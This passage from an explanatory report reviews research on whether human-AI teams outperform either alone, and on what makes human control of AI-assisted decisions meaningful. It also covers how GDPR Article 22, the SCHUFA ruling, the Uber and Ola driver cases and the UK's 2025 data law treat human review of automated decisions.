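| | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
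| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it, while people who are worse can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, so their changes do more harm than good. Neither the meta-analysis nor the two tasks tested this hypothesis directly.

Cabrera and colleagues used prepared answers in place of a real AI and showed every participant 22 right answers and eight wrong ones. Seven of the eight errors fell in two groups of five items each, such as pictures of two similar woodpeckers. On those items, some participants saw a warning about how often the AI was right or which two birds it confused. In both tasks, only people who had these warnings did significantly better than unaided people.

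People without AI could tell the woodpeckers apart quite well. Those who saw the AI's answer did significantly worse, unless they also saw a warning. So the 90% seems to depend on knowing where the AI fails as well as on knowing birds.

The participants who judged reviews could have beaten the AI without being able to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. Each review was one or the other, so if the AI was right on only 20% of a group of reviews, the opposite answer was right on 80%. Anyone who reversed the AI's answer on both flagged groups and copied it everywhere else would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know what to do with the warning.

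In a third task, with satellite images, people alone scored about 90%. The same AI, which scored 73%, brought no significant gain, probably because people already noticed its errors and had little left to improve. Pairing an AI with a more accurate person therefore doesn't guarantee synergy, because the person must also make mistakes that the AI can correct.

In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams using generative AI beat people working alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger member, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, beating her is synergy, so the newer experiments don't clearly confirm the gain of 0.46 found in 2024.

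Synergy can also occur when the AI is better than the person. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. They also improved on questions the model could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying it.

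The conversation may explain the difference. When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to experiments in which the AI gave a single recommendation with an explanation, people gained only on questions the AI got right. On every question it got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. Most experiments in the 2024 analysis also gave people a recommendation and left the final choice to them. However, GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model makes fewer errors that a conversation could correct. The questions were also multiple-choice.

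An organisation should also be careful about whom it picks for the team. Riedl and Weidmann found that the people who did best alone were likely, but not certain, to do best with the AI. At least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with the AI could not be predicted from their ability to work alone.

### Whether people learn if the AI was right

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers in that analysis. In the typical study, participants had no practice, decided about 30 cases in a single session, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included outcome feedback (showing participants the correct answer, usually after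 each case).

Overall, studies with feedback averaged g = 0.12 against the better member and those without it −0.17, but both figures could be zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its advice:

| | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

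When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether they were right to trust it. A radiologist learns little from reading only that the software flagged a scan because of a bright spot. If she later finds out which bright spots were cancer, she can learn when that reason is a good one.

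This account is plausible, but the comparison is correlational. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have succeeded for other reasons, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this. When they checked whether any of the characteristics coded in the 2024 analysis could account for the pattern, its direction stayed the same.

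The positive figure also depends on only four studies that combined explanations with feedback. One of them, by Bansal and colleagues, supplied the single recommendations that Riedl and Weidmann re-analysed. They found that its teams would probably beat the better member on new items in two review-classification tasks, but not in a third task involving logical reasoning. People in the study still made errors by following the AI, even with feedback and explanations.

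Some experiments vary feedback directly, but they measure reliance instead of synergy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered difficult two-choice questions, discussed five of them with a language model and then answered again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. With feedback after each conversation, people followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the consistently right model 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48% of the time.

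Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence that the model was wrong. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), feedback increased people's reliance on an AI more consistently than explanations of how it worked. Both results fit the idea that feedback lets people raise or lower their reliance to match the AI's record.

Feedback therefore helps with both decision quality and human control, because a person who can't tell a reliable adviser from one that is always wrong will make worse decisions and gain little control from her power to override it. But many organisations can't easily provide feedback, because they learn the right answer late or, as with bail, for only some cases. Practice on old cases with known outcomes could partly replace it, but if the AI saw those cases in training, it will look better than it is.

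### Whether people could have known the right answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a more basic objection to using the experiments to assess people's judgment. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, they argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if an ideal reasoner could have made a better one from the same information. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well, even if it stays dry.

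In a hypothetical study, people decide whether to book a flight. They see the flight's details, a model's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and the model's confidence. The researchers tell them that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence score applies to this particular prediction or to all predictions for flights with such details. Even an ideal reasoner couldn't work out the chance of a delay from this information, so if participants follow the model when it is wrong, the researchers can't conclude that they relied on it too much.

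Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of decisions with AI, 39 of which used tasks with a right answer. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition. Hullman and colleagues also found studies in which the AI's accuracy differed from what participants had been told. Cabrera and colleagues knowingly told participants that the AI was 90% accurate when it was 73% accurate. As they point out, this equally affected everyone who used the AI, so it doesn't bias the comparison between people with and without warnings. But it makes the comparison with the AI alone less fair, because a sensible participant would have trusted the AI too much.

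Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show whether AI made people more accurate, so the objection does not affect the pooled scores. It does undermine the inference that teams fall short because people reason badly, since the experimenters often withheld information that people needed to reason well. Before blaming its staff for poor overrides, an organisation can easily check that they know how common each outcome is, how often the AI is right on different kinds of case, and how serious each kind of error is.

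### Explanations and division of labour

The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues reached different results about AI explanations. In the 2024 analysis, teams did about equally well with and without them, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers focus less on explanations. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002), but the researchers report no matching gain in synergy.

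Such results may be mixed partly because explanations differ in how much useful information they contain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little that people couldn't already see. Explanations from generative AI may contain more useful information than the highlighted words that older systems produced, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the difference between the analyses.

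The 2024 analysis included too few relevant experiments to show whether dividing the labour between a person and an AI helps. Only three of its 106 experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance, and the average effect of 0.22 was not clearly different from zero. In one, therapists assessing patients' exercises gave an AI feedback on which features mattered, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were worse than the summaries people wrote alone.

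By 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had found that teams that divided the work showed larger gains over people alone than other teams did (p = 0.005). They also did better when compared with their better member, human or AI, working alone (p = 0.031). The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as the task. The researchers treat both findings as ideas to test in controlled experiments.

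### What to check before forming a team

- Compare the person and the AI alone on the same cases. If the AI is better, expect the team to beat the person but not the AI. This is firm as an average, since both meta-analyses found the overall pattern, but Riedl and Weidmann's conversations are an exception.
- If the person is better, check that she makes mistakes the AI could correct. This is tentative: the 2024 analysis found a gain in such teams, but the 2026 analysis did not clearly confirm it.
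- Find out whether the person will soon learn which answers were right. The experiments by Jones and colleagues are firm evidence that feedback helps people tell good advisers from bad ones. The evidence from Berger and colleagues that it produces synergy is tentative.
- Tell the person where the AI fails and what each error costs. This is tentative. Hullman and colleagues show why people need such information, but the evidence that it creates synergy comes mainly from the bird task.
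- See whether the person and the AI can each take the part of the task they do better. This is tentative, because the support comes from correlations in the 2026 analysis.
- Don't count on explanations alone to make the team better than its AI. This is tentative too, since the two meta-analyses disagree about their effect on augmentation and neither found that they increased synergy.

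## Deciding what counts as meaningful human control

When an AI decides better than a person, keeping the person involved usually makes decisions less accurate. An organisation that accepts this loss to keep human control needs to know what the person must be able to do for that control to be real. Campaigners and diplomats first debated this question about weapons that choose their own targets, and the phrase "meaningful human control" comes from that debate.

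### From weapons to other decisions

*Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, is an early source of the phrase "meaningful human control". It criticised the British government's policy on fully autonomous weapons as ambiguous. A defence minister had told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet in a 2011 document, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and had said this could be legal. Article 36 replied that a person always sets some parameters of such a weapon's mission and that this is not enough, so a promise of human control alone rules out very little.

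The group called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The operator and planners would need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why the system had suggested a particular object as a target. A person would have to start the attack with a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than "pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

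By 2014 the phrase "meaningful human control" was central to UN talks on autonomous weapons, as Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI*. But people often left out the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, warned that without those words the phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. The same ambiguity arises in a hospital, where someone may control the purchase of screening software, the threshold at which it flags a scan, or the decision to recall one woman.

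States have still not agreed on what counts as meaningful human control over weapons. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

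Researchers have applied the phrase "meaningful human control" to self-driving cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) describes the purpose of such control as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

### Tracking and tracing

Much of this later work builds on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, in which the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being in the loop is not enough for control. A person may be able to influence only one part of a process when other parts matter more morally. She may also lack the information, options or psychological capacity to respond well, for example if her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

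Their own account starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This control has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that it would usually recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A man with severe agoraphobia may see that he ought to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to do it, so he lacks this kind of control. Second, the process must be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance and can't disown the result, whereas a victim of brainwashing reasonably can.

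Fischer and Ravizza do not think responsibility requires a human power that escapes ordinary causes. This suits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because it means people can still be responsible for a decision after handing part of it to a machine. They treat the people and the machine together as the process that produces the decision, and they turn the two parts of guidance control into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

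Tracking requires the whole process to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The response has to be robust, meaning that the system would behave differently if the morally relevant facts, or the reasons of the people behind it, were different. This idea of robustness comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

One of their examples is an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because the wolf photographs have snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf, so it fails to track the relevant facts despite its perfect record. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still satisfy tracking if the road authority gives it lanes that cyclists cannot enter, which keep it out of situations it would handle badly. Screening software whose score depended on the make of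 the scanner would fail tracking as the classifier does, but it could satisfy tracking if the hospital used it only with the one make on which it had proved reliable.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to meet two conditions. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. She need not be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

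An airline pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system can satisfy the tracing condition by checking beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do, including overriding it when the rules require that. If he could have checked but did not, responsibility traces back to that omission. If the designers made checking impossible, responsibility may trace back to them.

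Tracing fails when understanding and responsibility belong to different people. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but expect commanders to answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so it is outside meaningful human control even though nobody means to misuse it. A hospital would have the same problem if its software supplier knew that the program did badly on dense breast tissue but the radiologist who signed the results did not.

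A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. In another of their cases, a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what she wants and she is clearly culpable, so it is under meaningful human control.

The definition also leaves open which people's reasons the system must track. They may be the reasons of designers, managers or legislators rather than the operator's. For example, if hospital managers raise the software's threshold to reduce recalls, the software responds to the managers' reasons, and the system may count as under human control even though the radiologist at the screen has hardly any control. Saying that a decision is under meaningful human control is therefore not very informative without also saying who controls which part of it.

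### Four properties for designers

Engineers cannot easily build a system to the specification "responds to the relevant moral reasons". In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), a group that included van den Hoven, proposed four properties that are more practical. In one of their two test cases, a hiring system, job applicants answer set questions on video, and software scores them on traits such as creativity from their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. It learned to do this from interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists everyone above it for the next round. Neither the applicants nor the employer get an explanation of the scores.

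First, the system should have explicit boundaries. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the moral conditions under which a system should operate, and call the result a "moral operational design domain". For the hiring system, these conditions would include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in how they present themselves. Such reasons can conflict, so people have to discuss them and write down what they decide. They may decide that AI should not be used for the task.

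People and AI also need compatible models of the task and of each other's abilities. In a car, it is dangerous for the driver to think the software is still steering after it has handed control back. In hiring, misunderstandings are more likely to come from words such as "teamwork", because a score that reflects what earned good evaluations in the past may not measure what the manager now wants.

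The third property is an ordering, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from work by Flemisch and colleagues on human-machine systems:

Responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for what she has the authority to control, and have authority only over what she is able to control. A manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs the software's list has authority without the matching ability. An organisation that wants a reviewer to bear more responsibility must therefore first give her more skill, time or information, and then more authority.

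Finally, explicit links should connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility. Whoever makes a morally significant choice, such as setting the pass mark, should know at the time that she is responsible for its effects. An investigator should also be able to find the human choices behind any outcome, which requires the organisation to log them.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that a system that completely lacks any one of these four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all of them does not guarantee it. The properties came from structured brainstorming among researchers from several disciplines, who did not test in that work whether systems designed this way are easier to control.

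### What an overseer needs

Both of these accounts describe whole systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what an individual needs to oversee an AI effectively, and they treat "effectively" as a synonym of "meaningfully". They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and they set four conditions for oversight to be effective.

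| Condition | What the person needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the system or its effects | The stop button is broken, or the process ignores her input by default |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and what each intervention would do | She cannot tell whether a score is wrong |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it through | The work is so dull that her mind wanders, or she has not slept |
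| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing risk, with due regard for other interests | A racist admissions officer overrides high scores for people of colour |

Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option" and distinguish it from a real but unattractive option, such as a working button that halts a whole production line. The distinction is useful, but an unattractive option can also leave people with little control in practice. Sterz and colleagues recognise that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a bad output pass because she fears she can't justify rejecting it. They count this as a possible failure of intentions.

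Intentions can also fail without bad will. A personnel manager may have to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. These duties conflict if she can only correct the unfairness by inviting people who look weaker on paper.

Sterz and colleagues define a person as morally responsible exactly when she meets the first three conditions, which are having the power, the knowledge and the self-control to affect the outcome. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. An organisation cannot make a reviewer morally responsible by writing it into her job description if she lacks any of the three.

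A single reviewer seldom has enough information to deal with every kind of risk. For instance, software may treat one group of patients unfairly on average without any single result looking odd. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore divide oversight into layers, using the example of a program that looks for bleeding in head scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the program's report on one patient. In the systemic layer, people look at results over days or weeks, and a safety officer who sees performance drifting may have the program retrained or restricted to certain patients. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by requiring retraining after complaints from patients. People in different layers have to communicate, because the radiologist can correct a report but can't fix the fault in the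 program that keeps causing the errors.

In every layer, people monitor and intervene. Monitoring works only if the relevant information reaches them in time and they notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervening requires the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. For example, a safety officer may have the authority to switch off a program but be unable to do so because the hospital depends on it for all its night-time scans.

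Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. The person can take over when the AI fails, detect and correct its errors, or rely on it so well that the team achieves synergy. The average team in the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues fell short of synergy, so an organisation that equated control with synergy would have to conclude that most teams lack control. The two less demanding forms are a more realistic standard, and a team can meet them even if its AI would be slightly more accurate alone.

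Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that focusing on the person and the machine overlooks how professionals learn to judge by talking to colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. Banks expects confident AI output to lead professionals to consult each other less, gradually weakening the expertise that oversight depends on. This prediction is plausible but has not yet been shown for oversight.

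### Three hard cases

Suppose a reviewer can veto any of the AI's decisions but doesn't know enough to tell the good ones from the bad. Sterz and colleagues would say she has causal power but lacks epistemic access, so she is neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible for errors she could not recognise. Her authority also exceeds her ability in the ordering of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could still consider the system as a whole to be under human control if somebody else understood it and accepted responsibility.

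Such a veto can also make decisions worse. In the clinic from the earlier example, the AI alone was right on 880 of 1,000 scans. If the reviewer reversed 50 of its answers at random, she would on average correct six errors and introduce 44, leaving 842 scans right. Teaching her where the AI fails would improve both her control and the decisions. If that is impossible, the clinic loses little by restricting her veto to errors obvious enough for her to recognise.

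The accounts disagree more about a fully automatic system that tracks human reasons well. For example, a benefits agency's software could decide every claim as the legislature intended and adapt when the legislature changes the rules, while a senior official understands the software and answers for it. This system satisfies both tracking and tracing, so for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven it may be under meaningful human control, although nobody approves any claim. Sterz and colleagues do not limit oversight to approving single decisions either, since they count adjusting parameters and reversing faulty decisions as ways to intervene. The system fails the standard that Article 36 set for attacks, because no person takes a positive action in each case.

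Scholars of autonomous weapons have had the same dispute. Some, including Peter Asaro, hold that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an effect from a distance in time and space. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the machines well enough to plan for them.

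Whether the benefits agency's automatic system is under meaningful human control depends on what the control is for. If the purpose is to make policy follow human reasons and have someone answer for it, the system can qualify. It doesn't qualify if claimants are owed a person's attention to their own circumstances, as some laws require. A good record isn't enough to show that the system qualifies, since the wolf classifier had one too. The agency would also have to vary the facts and the rules and check whether the decisions changed accordingly, which is much harder with AI agents that plan their own actions.

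The third case is a person who is blamed for something she could not prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built or ran it.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. It emerged only later that managers had left a recurring filter problem unsolved and had told workers to cut corners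 when testing valves.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. The operators had causal power but lacked epistemic access, which the designers of the control room had failed to give them. All the accounts would therefore move much of the responsibility to designers and managers. The case differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible, because designers and managers were responsible but the public blamed the operators.

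The case shows the danger of treating accountability as a substitute for control. Article 36 asked for accountability together with information and action. An organisation that provides only accountability, by having someone sign, creates a crumple zone. The people who sign may sense this. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. Such feelings don't determine who is responsible, but people who feel they can't affect the result have less reason to pay attention.

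### Is the concept too vague to use?

Critics complain that these accounts give designers no guidance on what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite objections that meaningful human control is ill-defined and ignores the operational context. According to Liu and Xu, it has no universally accepted definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. The accounts do rely on vague words. Tracking concerns the "relevant" reasons, and Sterz and colleagues ask for "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions.

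Sterz and colleagues reply that they left these words vague on purpose, because any fixed standard would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others. A factory robot that works beside people may need a stop button. For software that advises a university on admissions, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its output and report problems to the supplier.

Others have answered the critics with more specific guidance. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) combines the four conditions with research on job design, and advises designers to make the overseer's contribution feel meaningful and to help her master the work. Gaube and colleagues offer organisations a template for recording who oversees what, which signals they receive, what authority they have and how they can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.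 In the hiring case, the completed template showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave it to the other.

These replies show that the concept can guide design, at least by exposing faults that an organisation would otherwise overlook, but not that it can settle disputes. Sterz and colleagues, like Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, let the context determine how much control is enough. A company and its critics could accept the same four conditions and still disagree about whether two minutes per case give a reviewer enough knowledge. Part of the disagreement is about values. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people may disagree about whether a system satisfies tracking because they disagree about which moral reasons count, and a more precise definition would not resolve that. An organisation can, however, state in advance who should control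 what, and what would show that this person lacks that control.

### Control at each stage of a decision

Such a statement has to cover more than the moment of choice. The table applies the conditions of knowledge and causal power to each stage of a decision, from setting its goals to hearing appeals.

| Stage | What a person must know | What she must be able to change | Sign that control is missing |
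|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and criteria | What the AI's score measures, how that differs from the real aim, and what each kind of error costs | The target, the pass mark, and whether to use AI at all | Nobody can say who chose the pass mark, or why |
| Selecting cases and information | Which cases and facts the AI filters out, and by what rule | The filter, and which files she can open | Reviewers see only what the AI passes on |
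| Generating options | What alternatives exist beyond the AI's list | The list, by adding or restoring options | No final decision ever comes from outside the list |
| Recommending | The grounds for the advice, and where the AI tends to fail | Whether and when advice appears, and whether to ask for more evidence | The reviewer can repeat the score but can't give a reason for or against it |
| Choosing | The facts of the case and the consequences of each choice | The decision itself, with enough time and no penalty for disagreeing | Quotas leave time only to accept |
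| Carrying out | What will happen, when, and what is still reversible | The action, by pausing, stopping or undoing it | The action takes effect before an objection can |
| Reviewing | Results over many cases and for each group, including rejected cases | The model, the pass mark and the staff's instructions | The same error recurs after staff have reported it |
| Hearing appeals | What the first decision rested on, and the affected person's own account | The outcome, and the rule that produced it | The appeal consists of running the same software again |

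The signs are reasons to look more closely, not proof, since a list of options may be so good that nobody needs to choose anything outside it.

Different people can control different stages. In a hospital, managers and clinicians might set the criteria together, the radiologist would make the decision, a safety officer would review results, and someone independent of them would hear complaints. But at each stage, at least one person needs both the knowledge and the power to act on it. If the safety officer sees the errors but only the supplier can change the threshold, nobody controls that stage unless the hospital connects the two.

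Many organisations have only one human check, which is that a person must approve the final choice. That person has little control if the AI has already decided the earlier stages. Suppose 1,000 people apply for five jobs. Hiring software like that in the example of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues passes 50 of them and recommends five, and nobody looks at the other 950 applications. A manager must approve every appointment, and she may reject any name and choose another from the 50. Suppose also that 40 of the 1,000 have the kind of creativity she wants, but the software, which learned from old staff evaluations, passes only ten of them. However carefully she reads the files, she can't appoint the other 30, and she will never find out that they applied.

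Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the things that help an overseer, because it lets her study the few cases she receives properly instead of skimming them all. But the filter also determines which of the AI's mistakes she can discover, so someone has to check the filter itself. If the manager read 100 random applications from the 950 rejected, she would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 30. If she could then redefine creativity or lower the pass mark, she would have more influence over who gets the jobs than she had by approving five names.

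Controlling only the early stages would not be enough either. An applicant with a stammer might get a low score for his tone of voice under criteria that work well for nearly everyone else. The manager could not have foreseen every such case when she set the criteria, so the applicant needs someone who can review his interview and change the result.

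## Meeting the legal duties of human involvement

Some laws require a person to take part in a decision whether or not she improves it. Courts and regulators then have to judge whether she made the decision or only signed off on it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Human review helps determine whether a decision counts as automated, and data protection law also requires it in some cases, for example when someone asks for a person to reconsider a machine's decision.

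### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The UK kept these rights after leaving the EU (Fieldfisher's *Article 22 GDPR* reproduces the text) and did not replace the article until 2026.

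In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody approve whatever the software recommends. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

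The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges reasoned that applicants would lose their protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the bank could not explain a score that another company had produced. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

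The ruling does not define "strongly", which matters for teams with an accurate AI. If the AI's recommendations are right 98% of the time, an ideal reviewer agrees with 98 in every 100, while a reviewer who never opens a file agrees with all 100, so the agreement rate hardly distinguishes them. British guidance from 2019, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), combined two signs: reviewers routinely agree with the system, and they cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Under that approach, an organisation with a very good AI can defend a high agreement rate if it has evidence of what the reviewers did.

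### The Uber and Ola drivers

Uber failed to produce such evidence in a case that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. The company said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated, and that two team members had to agree before a driver lost his account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021 as sufficient human involvement.

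The appeal judges, however, considered the human involvement little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear how far its employees had correctly assessed the relevant data, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before the decision. Requiring two reviewers did not help Uber because it could not show that either had exercised any judgment.

In a parallel case, the court also ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles that its software assigned to drivers, which influenced the rides they received. These rulings concerned the drivers' right to information and did not by themselves give them their jobs back. Uber was slow to comply with its order, and the Amsterdam District Court later awarded €584,000 in penalty payments to two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, according to Business & Human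 Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a different case, which began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The French regulator's announcement, *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber is appealing. According to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), the company says that people now take part in such decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

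Hennis stresses that an organisation can't shift this duty to its software supplier by contract. The supplier's documents may show that the tool is accurate, but not that anyone looked at the output before it cost a driver his income. Under SCHUFA, a supplier may also have duties of its own if its customers follow its scores closely enough.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK put the word "meaningful" into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling (using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour).

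The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organisation may let software decide if it follows Article 22C, which requires it to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

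Human involvement therefore has different legal effects in the UK and the EU. A company without real reviewers may be breaking a prohibition in the EU, but in the UK it can often continue lawfully if it admits that its decisions are automated and offers the safeguards.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the test in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person involved should:

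- review the decision at a point where the review can still change the result
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria every time she makes a decision about someone. Checking a sample is not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, since it happens long before the software decides about any particular person. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

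These criteria affect any organisation that wants software to decide the easy cases and people to decide the hard ones. The easy cases are still automated decisions in law if they significantly affect people, even if the division is sensible. The same problem applies to the hiring manager in the earlier example, who chose carefully among 50 candidates but never saw the other 950.

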